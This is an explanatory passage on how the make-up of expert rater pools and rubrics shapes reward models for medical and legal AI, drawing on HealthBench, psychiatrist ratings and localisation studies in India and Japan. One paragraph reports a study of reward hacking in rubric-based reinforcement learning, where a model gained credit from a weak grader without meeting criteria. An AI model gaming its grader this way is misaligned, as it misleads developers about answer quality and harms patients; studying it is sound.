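The starting model also matters, and it rarely gives two replies equal probability. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of replies with two small language models, the starting model usually gave one reply nearly all the probability. In the referral example, the starting model's effect depends on β. Suppose it advises referral one time in ten. With β at 0.1, the specialists' majority would still prevail, and the trained model would favor referral by about 530 to one. With β at 1, the trained model would advise referral only 21% of the time, because the starting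 model's tendency not to refer would outweigh the doctors' preference.

These figures describe the end point that the formula implies, and developers can reduce the effect by stopping training early. Xiao and colleagues propose changing the penalty so that the model gives answers in the same proportions as the reward model's preferences. In an experiment with Llama-2-7B, a version of this method reduced the measured mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57. In the example, a perfect version would advise referral 70% of the time, which matches the pool but still not the profession. Two patients with the same symptom could also get different advice by chance. A developer might reasonably prefer consistent advice, but that advice would then depend on which side has the majority in the pool.

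### Three or more answers

When there are more than two possible answers, the learned reward can rank them differently than a majority of the raters would. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's workplace. They prove that a reward model trained on comparisons pooled across hidden contexts ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers.

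Suppose that there is now a third reply, "see your doctor tomorrow". Specialists supply 60% of the judgements and always rank the replies in the order refer, tomorrow, wait. Community doctors supply the other 40% and rank them tomorrow, wait, refer. The Borda counts are:

- "Refer now" beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average of 0.60.
- "See your doctor tomorrow" beats "refer now" 40% of the time and "wait and see" every time, for an average of 0.70.
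- "Wait and see" beats "refer now" 40% of the time and never beats "see your doctor tomorrow", for an average of 0.20.

The reward model gives the highest score to "see your doctor tomorrow", even though 60% of judgements prefer "refer now" to it. If "wait and see" were left out of the comparisons, "refer now" would score highest. The outcome can therefore depend on which replies the raters are shown as well as on who the raters are. With "wait and see" included, "refer now" comes first only when specialists supply more than two-thirds of the judgements.

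One could defend the compromise, since nobody ranked it last. But Borda counts give raters a reason to misreport their views, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the specialists in the example falsely ranked "see your doctor tomorrow" last, its average would fall to 0.40 and "refer now" would win with 0.60. Most paid raters probably don't plan to misreport, but a professional body with a stake in referral rules might.

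Comparisons also don't record how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, where 80% of the users who give feedback come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them, but it may determine whether the other users can afford college. Because each comparison counts the same, the reward model learns to favor answers that omit it.

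A medical pool could have a similar problem. Suppose most doctors slightly prefer a reply without advice on the cost of a drug, while those who work in poor districts prefer one with it, because they know that some patients will stop taking a drug they can't afford. If few of the raters work in poor districts, their judgements will barely change the score, however much is at stake. Pooling ranks answers in the same order as their average benefit under some conditions, for example if the differences between raters follow the same pattern for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

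### How rubrics carry a pool's choices

With rubrics, a pool's norms enter the reward through the criteria that its members write and the points they attach to them. *Rubrics as Rewards* uses the basic formula, in which the reward is the points an answer earns divided by the points available:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

Suppose a specialist and a community doctor each assign points to the same three criteria for an answer about a patient. The answer should send the patient to hospital tonight, list warning signs, and arrange a check-up tomorrow. The specialist gives these criteria 8, 4 and 2 points, and the community doctor gives them 3, 5 and 6. An answer that sends the patient to hospital and lists the warning signs scores 12 out of 14 on the specialist's rubric and 8 on the community doctor's. An answer that lists the warning signs and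 arranges a check-up scores 6 and 11, respectively. The two rubrics therefore rank the answers in opposite order, even though their criteria are the same.

If the specialist had left out the check-up, a model would get no points for arranging one, and the omission would be hard to notice in the finished rubric. The rubric also doesn't record disagreement about the points. A pooled preference of 70% shows that 30% of judgements went the other way, but "8 points" doesn't show that other doctors would have given 3. If a single doctor writes the rubric for a question, that doctor's norm enters the reward without input from other doctors.

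One of the rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* combines a fact with a judgement. It grades answers to a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula puts the full correction at 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. The rubric makes "about 150" an essential criterion. When the researchers trained with explicit weights, they gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. The weights of the seven criteria for this question add up to 5.3, so an answer that met all the others but suggested a different starting dose would score at most 81%. The figure of 150 came from whoever wrote the reference answer, not from the formula alone, and a model trained on this rubric would learn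 that person's degree of caution.

The same researchers tested how much the weights matter. On 1,000 HealthBench cases, a model trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2%, compared with 38.8% without the importance labels and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. In this test, the range of criteria mattered more than their weights. Rubrics written by a language model led to a score of 35.9% when it had a reference answer and 32.0% when it didn't, compared with 34.8% for rubrics written by humans. But these scores are averages over many questions, so models trained with different weights could score the same overall and still give opposite advice about going to hospital.

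The pool still influences the reward when the weights are removed. In *ConRub-Med*, all criteria count equally, but if a pool writes three criteria about referral and one about care at home, referral still counts three times as much. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum of points with a statistical model that uses the pattern of met and unmet criteria as evidence of an answer's quality. The reward then depends less on the points experts assigned, but their choice of criteria still determines what can count as evidence.

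A language model usually judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and this changes how much each criterion counts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's actual influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. If "mentions an ambulance" and "is suitably cautious" are worth 5 points each, but the gap is 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the vaguer second, their actual influence is 4.5 and 1.5. Norms are often harder to state precisely than facts, so they may lose influence this way, although Fan and colleagues did not test that. There is also no obvious fix, because when they used the correct labels to equalise the gap across criteria, the share of answer groups that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%.

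Some of the pool's intentions can be lost in grading. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a weak language model as the grader. Three stronger models then checked the criteria for which the model had newly begun to earn credit. They unanimously rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. One common error was giving full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. For example, a doctor might write "refer tonight and explain why", and the model could earn the points without explaining anything.

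A stronger grader made fewer such errors, but it couldn't make up for gaps in the rubrics. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who compared the answers without rubrics preferred the original model's. The gains were mostly in completeness, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness got worse. The judges were all language models, so the result doesn't show what doctors would have preferred. It supports the worry about omissions, though, because training improved qualities the rubrics covered and worsened others that they didn't.

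The measured size of such losses depends on the grader. The medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lost 28.1 points on physicians' criteria when one judge model graded it, but only 8.2 when the judge came from the same family as the model that had supplied the training reward.

### Why more raters from the same source don't help

If a developer expands a pool from 100 doctors to 10,000 by recruiting through the same channels, the pool's average becomes more precise but no closer to the profession's.

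In the example with 80% specialists, the expected share for "refer now" is 70%. Chance typically moves the result by about 5 percentage points with 100 raters who each give one judgement, and by about half a point with 10,000. The expected share is 25 points above the profession's 45% in both cases.

The identity that Bradley and colleagues applied to vaccination surveys explains why. Meng introduced it in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) and called its three factors data quality (ρ, the correlation between people's answers and their presence in the sample), data quantity (the square root of (N − n) / n) and problem difficulty (σ, the spread of answers). The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any sample whose recorded answers are accurate.

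Suppose the profession has 100,000 doctors, each with a fixed opinion about the patient, and the pool has 1,000 of them. The quantity term is √99, or 9.95, and the spread is about 0.50. A ρ of only 0.05 is then enough to produce an error of 0.25. Most people would consider that correlation negligible, but it makes the pool of 1,000 only about as accurate as a random sample of four doctors.

If the pool grows to 10,000 with the same mix, the quantity term falls from 9.95 to 3, but ρ rises from 0.05 to 0.17, so the error stays the same. ρ rises because the pool still over-represents specialists and now covers a larger share of the profession, which makes being in the pool more strongly correlated with a doctor's opinion. More recruits would reduce the error only if they came from a different source.

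Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, for which he estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people's reports that they would vote for Donald Trump. Even with a bias that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, were only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. He warns that when a sample is biased, more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

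The false confidence comes from error bars that measure only random error. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains that error bars should reflect the total error. For the pool of 10,000 doctors, a conventional 95% interval would run from about 69% to 71%. A developer could conclude from it that the profession clearly favours referral, even though most of its members would wait.

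Adding raters still reduces the effect of random mistakes, such as a doctor misreading a dose or clicking the wrong button. A large pool is therefore more useful for questions of fact than for questions on which the groups have different norms.

### When the make-up of the pool doesn't matter

If the groups agree, any mixture of them gives the same result. If 95% of specialists and 95% of community doctors would send a patient with crushing chest pain to hospital, the pooled preference for doing so is 95%, whatever the share of each group in the pool.

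The balance between two groups in a pool doesn't matter if opinion is split the same way in both. If 55% of specialists and 55% of community doctors prefer to refer a patient, the profession is deeply divided, but adding more of either group has no effect. In Meng's terms, σ is large but ρ is close to zero. The pool could still be skewed in some other way, for example towards younger doctors, so agreement between two groups doesn't show that the pool is representative.

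When two groups of raters prefer the same answer at different rates, the mix of raters affects how strongly the learned reward favours that answer, but not which answer it favours. If specialists prefer referral 80% of the time and community doctors 60%, every mixture falls between those figures and favours referral, but the reward gap ranges from 0.41 with only community doctors to 1.39 with only specialists. This difference could matter if the developer adds other rewards, such as one for short answers, that favour the opposite choice.

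Whether the pool matters also depends on how a developer uses the judgements. In the preference data examined in *Whose Gold?* (2026), crowd workers and screened experts disagreed substantially about individual items but ranked the tested models in exactly the same order. A developer who only needs to know which of a few models is best might therefore get the same answer from either pool, although according to the paper, the order would probably change with more than a handful of models. A reward model, however, learns from the individual items, on which the two pools disagreed.

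The mix of raters can also stop mattering if the model's input includes the reason they disagree. For example, specialists may choose referral because they picture a patient already in an emergency department, while community doctors may choose waiting because they picture someone who has walked into a local surgery. If the case description gives the setting, a reward model can learn to favour referral in the first setting and waiting in the second. *MiCRo* (2025) takes a related approach, treating preferences as a mixture of subgroups' rewards and letting each subgroup's weight depend on the context.

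This works only if the training data contain enough judgements from suitable raters for each setting and users tell the model which setting they are in. A patient typing a question at home may not mention it. And if specialists and community doctors still disagree about the same patient in the same setting, knowing the setting doesn't settle whose judgement the model should follow.

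## Studies in which different experts judge the same outputs

A skewed pool of raters gives a model misleading feedback only if its members judge answers differently from the rest of their profession. Studies in which several professionals judge the same AI answers give the most direct evidence of how much professionals' judgments differ. The two most detailed studies seem to contradict each other. In HealthBench, which physician graded an answer explained almost none of the variation in grades, but in a study of three psychiatrists, changing the rater could move the average score by more than 1.5 points on a five-point scale.

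### What HealthBench's physicians disagreed about

Each case in HealthBench's grading data consists of a conversation, a model's answer and one rubric criterion. Physicians read all three and recorded whether the answer met the criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

To find out where the variation in the grades came from, Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model that treats each grade as a sum:

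grade = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's difficulty + remainder

Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. The first two figures are *intraclass correlations* (ICCs), the share of variation due to a particular source. Some criteria were much harder to meet than others, but few physicians were noticeably generous or harsh overall. When Borgohain and Mariathas excluded the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

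They interpret the remainder as inconsistency among physicians, made up of personal reactions to particular cases and chance. That overstates the disagreement, because their model has no term for the case. Even when every physician agrees that one answer meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between the two answers is part of the remainder.

The disagreement rate gives a rough idea of how much this matters. When two physicians give yes-or-no grades, the variation within a case is half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.11 here. The total variation is 0.18, so about 61% of it is disagreement about the same case. The other 39% consists of the 15.8% attributed to the criterion and about 23% from differences between answers that the physicians recognised. By this estimate, those differences make up more than a quarter of the variation not attributed to the criterion.

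In HealthBench, physicians disagreed most often when a conversation had missing or ambiguous information. Physician-approved tags separate these conversations from those in which the medicine itself is uncertain. The disagreement rate was 28.0% where information was missing or ambiguous, 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where neither applied. Medical uncertainty alone made almost no difference, possibly because doctors who would choose different treatments can still agree on whether an answer admitted that the evidence was mixed.

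When information is missing, the make-up of a rater pool could affect the grades. A doctor who doesn't know how old or how ill a patient is may imagine the kind of patient she usually sees. If hospital doctors imagine sicker patients than community doctors do, the two groups' grades will differ systematically. Borgohain and Mariathas did not test this explanation, and the tags accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

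The data also have gaps. In 94.1% of cases, exactly two physicians graded the output, so most disagreements are ties that don't show which physician differed from the rest of the profession. No physician graded the same case twice, so a consistent personal standard can't be distinguished from a momentary lapse. Lapses may be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reviewed the same breast biopsies a second time and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time for one ambiguous type of abnormality.

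The researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the kinds of cases they graded. They found no sign that physicians disagreed less on cases in their own specialty, but they acknowledge that this measure was too crude to rule out such a difference.

These data can't be used to test whether grading differs by country, because they identify the physicians only by anonymous numbers. It would also be hard to find national groups by looking for physicians who grade alike. The 186 physicians form 17,205 possible pairs, and if the cases were spread evenly, each pair would have graded only about two of the same cases. OpenAI could run this comparison if it has kept a record of where each physician practised.

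### How much information the labels carry

A physician who grades 327 cases does not supply 327 independent opinions, because her leniency affects all of them. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of labels per physician and the ICC is the share of variation due to the physician. HealthBench's physicians supplied about 327 labels each, which gives 1 + 326 × 0.024, or about 8.8. Dividing the 60,896 labels by 8.8 gives about 6,900, so for estimating an average, they carry about as much information as 6,900 labels each from a different physician.

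That is still plenty for estimating the overall average pass rate, which was 77%. Its margin of error grows from about 0.3 percentage points to about 1.

By the same calculation, adding physicians raises the effective number more than having the same physicians grade more cases. If the same 186 physicians graded twice as many cases, the effective number would rise from 6,900 to about 7,300, and it could never exceed 7,750 however many cases they graded. If 372 physicians had split the existing work instead, it would be about 12,400.

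Estimates for small strata are affected most. If five of the physicians practised in the same country and each supplied the average number of labels, their roughly 1,600 labels would be only as informative as about 185 independent ones. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the label count would think the country was well covered.

These figures are based on every physician supplying the same number of labels. If half of them had supplied 90% of the labels, the effective total would be about 4,400 instead of 6,900. The calculation also does not account for the many labels that share a case or a criterion. This matters little for conclusions about HealthBench's own 34 criteria, but for conclusions about medical criteria in general, applying the same formula to the criterion's 15.8% gives the equivalent of only about 215 independent labels.

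The calculation applies to averages. Clustering is less of a problem when the same physicians grade two models, because a lenient physician is lenient to both. The calculation also leaves out selection bias, which is a separate source of error on top of the random error.

### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, studied fewer raters in more depth. They wrote messages from fictional people with mental health problems, varying how serious each problem was and how openly the person described it. In one message about drinking, the writer hints that his after-work routine has become more elaborate, while in another he says outright that he is drinking more and that hangovers are affecting his job. Four language models produced 360 responses to these messages.

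Three psychiatrists rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and severity of potential harm. They first spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on examples, and they didn't know which model had written each response.

Agreement among the psychiatrists was poor on every factor. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for the response, which is the share of variation in ratings due to the response being rated, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. The psychiatrists agreed most on active listening and least on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly a response explains the model's limits and recommends professional help.

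Much of the disagreement on boundaries came from a consistent gap between two raters. Rater A's scores averaged 3.82 and Rater C's averaged 2.13. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including nearly all of those that A gave a 4.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different outlooks. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and considered its boundaries adequate if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed that users differ in culture and circumstances that the model can't detect, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional.

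Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three disagreed because they held coherent clinical philosophies, not because they misunderstood the task. The interviews support this, but the rating scale may also explain part of the disagreement. A 4 requires a "clear role statement" and a response without a disclaimer gets a 2, so C's marks seem closer to the written scale than A's. The gap might have been smaller if the researchers had asked separately whether the response said it came from an AI, which is a matter of fact, and whether it needed to, which is a matter of professional norms.

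C gave high scores on the two harm factors, averaging 4.73 and 4.78. Jafari and colleagues interpret these scores as a sign that C saw more danger in the responses, but on the scale printed in their paper, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists followed that scale, C considered the responses safer than the other two did, but found the disclaimers inadequate.

Disagreement, measured as the average distance of the three ratings from their mean, was 0.60 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm, and 0.46 for responses that might punish behaviour linked to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers emphasise suicide and self-harm as the topics with the most disagreement, but it was very slightly higher for responses that might reinforce hallucinations (also 0.60 after rounding). The psychiatrists tended to disagree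 more on the most dangerous topics, though the difference between suicide and ADHD was only about a seventh of a point.

All three psychiatrists had trained in the United States, but they differed in experience and in the patients they treated, as well as in outlook. A had four years of experience and treated children and adolescents, B had 13 years and treated adults, and C had eight years and treated both. Because only one psychiatrist held each outlook, there is no way to tell whether the outlook came from specialty, training or personality. A developer would need to know that to predict which kinds of recruits would shift a model's advice.

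### What a larger pool could settle

Jafari and colleagues argue that neither averaging ratings nor adding more experts can resolve this kind of disagreement, but whether they are right depends on what needs to be resolved.

If the problem is that three ratings give an unstable average, more raters do help. The standard formula for the reliability of an average is

reliability = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

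where k is the number of raters and the ICC is again the share of variation due to the response. For boundaries, the factor with the worst agreement, the average of three psychiatrists has a reliability of 0.22. With 16 psychiatrists it would reach 0.60, which by the same convention is good. A second group of 16 drawn in the same way would then score the responses in a broadly similar way.

But a stable average can still describe a standard that nobody holds. If A gives a response a 4 and C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which on the printed scale means a partial disclaimer, though neither psychiatrist thinks the response contains a partial disclaimer. Adding raters can't settle whether an AI system must always say that it isn't a professional, because that is a question about what the system ought to do. Jafari and colleagues rightly recommend asking raters to state their outlook before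 they begin and keeping the ratings from each outlook separate.

However, estimating how common each outlook is requires more than three raters. Suppose that 10% of psychiatrists share C's strict standard. The chance that exactly one of three psychiatrists picked at random would hold it is 24%. If 60% share it, the chance is 29%. Jafari and colleagues' result is therefore almost as likely if only a small minority of psychiatrists share C's standard as if most do. With a random sample of 100 psychiatrists, a developer could estimate the proportion to within about 10 percentage points.

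A developer needs that estimate if the pool is meant to represent the profession as it practises. A hundred volunteers wouldn't provide it, because psychiatrists interested in AI might hold unusual views about what an AI system should be allowed to do. Jafari and colleagues note that such views probably influenced their raters.

### Why the two studies are compatible

The ICCs of 2.4% for HealthBench and 0.087 for the psychiatrists are both low, but they mean nearly opposite things. The HealthBench figure is the share of variation due to the physician, so a low value means that physicians were about equally lenient. The figure for the psychiatrists is the share due to the response, so a low value means that the ratings reflected little that the raters could agree on. Borgohain and Mariathas set their 2.4% beside an ICC of 0.43 for agreement between clinicians on another benchmark, although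 the two numbers measure different things.

A fairer comparison uses the same kind of ICC for both studies. By the rough estimate above, about 23% of the variation in HealthBench came from differences that physicians recognised between answers. Excluding the 15.8% due to the criterion makes this 23 out of 84, or about 0.28. The psychiatrists' ICCs for single factors range from 0.087 to 0.295. Agreement among HealthBench's physicians therefore seems to have been fairly low, about the same as the psychiatrists' agreement on their best factors.

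Physicians' judgements can also differ strongly even when the identity of the physician explains only a small share of the variation. For example, specialists might approve 90% of answers that send a patient to hospital and 50% of answers that keep the patient at home, while community doctors do the reverse.

| | Approve "go to hospital" | Approve "stay at home" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 90% | 50% | 70% |
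| Community doctors | 50% | 90% | 70% |

If the two kinds of answer are equally common, both groups approve 70% overall. The physician's share of the variation would be zero, because no doctor is more lenient than another on average. But a model trained mostly on specialists' labels would learn to send people to hospital, while one trained mostly on community doctors' labels would learn to keep them at home.

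The psychiatrists' ratings partly fit this pattern. Averaged over all eight factors, the gap between A and C was 0.55 points, a third of their gap on boundaries. An analysis of overall leniency alone would have missed most of the gap on boundaries.

HealthBench's physicians may also have had stable standards of their own on particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas mention that when they let each physician's leniency vary by criterion, the variation attributed to the criterion split in half. These personal standards would then account for about 8% of all variation, more than three times the share due to general leniency. They did not examine whether physicians with similar standards had anything else in common, such as a specialty.

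The tasks also differed in how much experts could apply their own professional norms. HealthBench's physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion that somebody else had chosen. A doctor who thinks an answer shouldn't send the patient to hospital can still agree that it does. The psychiatrists had to decide for themselves what adequate boundaries were, and they differed most on that question. When developers have experts write criteria or choose between whole answers, the experts can apply their own norms at least as much as the psychiatrists could, so the small differences in leniency in HealthBench's grading data are weak evidence that experts would differ little in those tasks.

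### Comparisons between groups of raters

Neither study compares groups of professionals with known traits, which a developer needs to know whether the mix of a pool matters. An earlier project, *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), compared ratings by physicians, health-equity experts and consumers from a wide range of demographic groups. Its researchers built EquityMedQA, a collection of medical questions designed to provoke biased or unfair answers, and tested the medical language models Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2.

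The researchers concluded that evaluations need raters with diverse backgrounds and expertise. Their design can catch problems that physicians tend to overlook, which recruiting more physicians can't do. For example, a physician might approve of advice to see a specialist because it is medically correct, while a patient without insurance would notice that it is useless to her.

In law, JudgmentBench allows a comparison by seniority. According to figures from Yang and colleagues, lawyers with four to seven years of experience chose the supposedly better document, nearly always the longer one, in 74% of comparisons, while those with at least 20 years chose it in 56%. Reward models trained separately on the two groups would both prefer the longer, more detailed document, but the model trained on the less experienced lawyers would prefer it much more strongly, with a reward gap of about 1.05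 compared with 0.24.

The result doesn't show which group had better judgement. Senior lawyers may be less impressed by length, or may have read less carefully. Only seven lawyers had 20 or more years of experience, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Yang and colleagues also broke down their results by task type and time spent, but not by whether lawyers came from large firms or from Snorkel. A developer choosing between those two sources therefore can't tell from the published results whether the choice would change what a model learns.

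### What agreement within a pool cannot reveal

Developers often report that their raters agreed with one another as evidence that the labels are good. But agreement can't reveal a bias that all the raters share. To see why, think of each rating as a sum:

rating = profession's average judgement + bias shared by the pool + rater's own deviation + chance

Subtracting one rater's score from another's for the same answer cancels the first two terms. Measures of agreement depend on these differences, so they contain no information about the shared bias, however large it is.

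Selecting for agreement can make a pool less representative. In the earlier example, 80% of specialists, 30% of community doctors and 45% of the profession as a whole preferred to refer a patient. Two doctors picked at random from the profession would disagree about half the time, while two specialists would disagree only 32% of the time. A developer who kept the pool with better agreement would therefore choose the specialists, whose rate of preferring referral was 35 percentage points above the profession's.

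A German benchmark shows that experts from a narrow pool can agree fairly well. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged AI answers to 200 exam-style questions. Pairs of physicians gave the same verdict on correctness 84% of the time. Their average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. All ten physicians were co-authors of the paper, and eight worked in university neurology departments.

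The narrow pool may not matter much for this task. The questions tested medical knowledge and the physicians could see a reference answer, so other doctors would probably have reached similar verdicts. The same ten physicians agreed much less on whether a question was easy, medium or hard, scoring only 0.21 on a related measure in which 1 is again perfect agreement. If neurologists find questions about the heart harder than cardiologists do, all ten could share that tendency, and comparing their ratings with one another would not reveal it.

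Removing one rater at a time also fails to reveal a bias that all the raters share. When Yang and colleagues removed each of their 51 lawyers in turn, the share of choices that favoured the better document stayed between 66.1% and 67.5%, so no single unusual lawyer drove the result. But the figure would have been just as stable if all 51 had been too fond of long documents, because the remaining 50 would have had the same preference each time.

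Training raters together can increase their agreement without making their ratings more representative of their profession. Jafari and colleagues kept their calibration session short partly because longer discussion might have led the psychiatrists to conform to one another. If a developer kept the three talking until C accepted A's view of disclaimers, the ICC for the response would be much higher, but the labels would reflect which psychiatrist was more persuasive.

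Checking an AI judge against the pool also fails to reveal errors that the experts share. In the German study, the best of nine language models reached a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' consensus, while individual physicians averaged 0.71 with the consensus of their colleagues. On these questions, the model could nearly stand in for a member of the panel. It would also reproduce any mistake that the whole panel made, and doing so would raise its agreement score.

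Raters who often disagree can still share a bias. The three psychiatrists disagreed about nearly everything, but all of them had trained in American institutions and may share assumptions about what help is available to someone in crisis. All three might approve of a response that tells a user in a country with few psychiatrists to see one this week. Only a rater who knows that country's services could point out that the advice is impossible to follow.

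## What happens when one pool's criteria are applied in another country

A developer who can't recruit doctors in every country may reuse criteria written by doctors elsewhere. Researchers in India and Japan tried this with HealthBench, whose physicians had together practised in 60 countries. They found that some answers lost points for advice that was correct locally.

Such a mismatch can have three causes. The raters may have written their own country's norms into the criteria. The criteria may be correct for a patient in the country where the case was originally set but wrong for a patient elsewhere. Or translation may have changed the meaning of the case, the criteria or the answer. The right repair depends on the cause. If a criterion requires a Brazilian telephone number, for example, recruiting more Japanese raters won't correct it unless someone also rewrites the criterion.

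### An Indian chatbot graded on HealthBench

The Myna Mahila Foundation, a non-profit in Mumbai, developed Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about sexual and reproductive health for women in an underserved community in the city. Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, tested it on questions from HealthBench. GPT-4 picked out 637 relevant queries from the benchmark's 5,000 conversations, and two people checked the selection. The researchers used the 330 that consisted of a single message. Myna Bolo answered 244 and gave no answer to the other 86, mainly because they mentioned places outside its knowledge base, such as Egypt and Germany, or needed specialist knowledge, such as diagnostic codes.

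HealthBench's automated grader scored the 244 answers against the physicians' criteria. Scores were consistently low, although local healthcare providers had rated several of the answers highly. Two of the paper's authors then read the answers to find out why. Both were native Hindi speakers, one with a background in public health and the other with training in sexual and reproductive health.

Some of their examples are convincing. One user asked whether she could breastfeed in public and what the laws were. Myna Bolo replied that India has no specific law against it, that people generally accept it, and that she could use a shawl for privacy. The answer missed a criterion that gave points for mentioning that the United States protects breastfeeding in public. Another user asked what it would cost to have an intrauterine device (IUD), a contraceptive, inserted. Myna Bolo told her that government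 hospitals do it free, that private doctors' fees vary, and that a pharmacy charges 150 to 300 rupees for the device. The criterion required the answer to explain insurance cover and prices of up to $1,300, or occasionally $3,500. Those prices could have deterred a woman who was entitled to free treatment.

The fish case is more mixed. When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, Myna Bolo recommended low-mercury fish sold in India, such as rohu and katla, and advised cooking them well. It missed a criterion that required a list of high-mercury fish to avoid, including king mackerel, shark and swordfish. Dey and colleagues object that these are largely examples from the American market. But Myna Bolo didn't name any fish to avoid, and mercury is just as harmful in India. A criterion for India could still require a list of fish to avoid, using examples from the Indian market.

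In another case, the answer itself seems weak. A 28-year-old woman wrote that she had given birth two weeks earlier, felt depressed, cried every day and couldn't sleep. She didn't know how to find therapy and asked for medicines, perhaps herbal ones. Myna Bolo told her it was normal to feel this way and suggested warm turmeric milk, chamomile tea, meditation and talking to her family. It advised her to see a doctor or therapist if the feelings didn't go away.

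The answer didn't meet a criterion that required examples of antidepressants, such as sertraline. Dey and colleagues point out that these drugs require a prescription in India and that the developers designed Myna Bolo not to suggest medication. But sertraline also requires a prescription in the United States, so the criterion may be a poor one for any chatbot. The answer also had faults unrelated to American norms. It didn't mention postpartum depression, ask whether the user had thought of harming herself or the baby, or explain how to find a therapist. It told her to wait and see, although Dey and colleagues say the chatbot should send such users directly to a healthcare provider. An Indian psychiatrist might also have given it a low score.

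Other examples have little to do with nationality. One query read "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" Myna Bolo answered as if 48 meant hours, while the criterion was based on 48 being the woman's age. The query would be ambiguous in other countries too. Another woman, who didn't say where she lived, asked for an accurate estimate of the cost of IVF. Myna Bolo gave Indian prices, but the criterion required estimates for America, the UK, Europe, Asia and Africa. That is reasonable for a chatbot that doesn't know where its users are, but Myna Bolo's users are in Mumbai.

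Dey and colleagues describe seven cases but don't report how many of the 244 answers the grader misjudged. They print only one criterion per case, without its points, and a HealthBench conversation usually has about a dozen, so readers can't tell how much foreign norms contributed to the low scores. Two of the authors work for the foundation that developed the chatbot. The study shows that HealthBench can penalise good local advice, but not how often it does.

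### Rebuilding 79 cases for Japan

*Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to measure the problem in Japan. It relied entirely on language models, and no Japanese doctor checked the results. GPT-4.1 translated all 5,000 HealthBench conversations into Japanese, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified 82% of the conversations, but only 39% of the rubrics, as usable in Japan without changes. The rubric figure counts each conversation's whole set of criteria as one item, so a single criterion that required an American helpline could put an entire rubric in the "needs adjustment" category.

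A later project by some of the same researchers brought in physicians. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted part of HealthBench to Japanese drugs, guidelines and services, a process known as *localisation*. They worked in four stages:

1. GPT-5.5 translated the conversations and criteria into Japanese and estimated how much each would have to change. The researchers drew 300 candidate cases from 15 specialties, all of them questions from patients or other lay users. They deliberately chose many cases that needed changes, and only 30 of the 300 seemed usable as translated.
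2. GPT-5.5 searched the web for Japanese sources and drafted a localised version of each case. Five specialist physicians worked through 80 of the cases. For every criterion, they could keep the plain translation, accept the draft, write their own version or delete it. They could also change the points.
3. Two other physicians reviewed each case without knowing whether a criterion came from the translation, the draft or a specialist. They also graded an AI answer to the case.
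4. A group of the paper's authors, led by the physicians among them, settled the remaining disagreements. They dropped one case, in which the user had asked for a translation from English to French.

This left 79 cases with 1,022 criteria. Typical changes replaced American blood-pressure categories with Japanese ones, or a blood thinner with the one Japanese doctors would use. Some criteria also needed new logic. In a pilot case about cough syrup, if only the drug's name had been replaced, the criterion would have penalised a correct statement about what the Japanese product contains.

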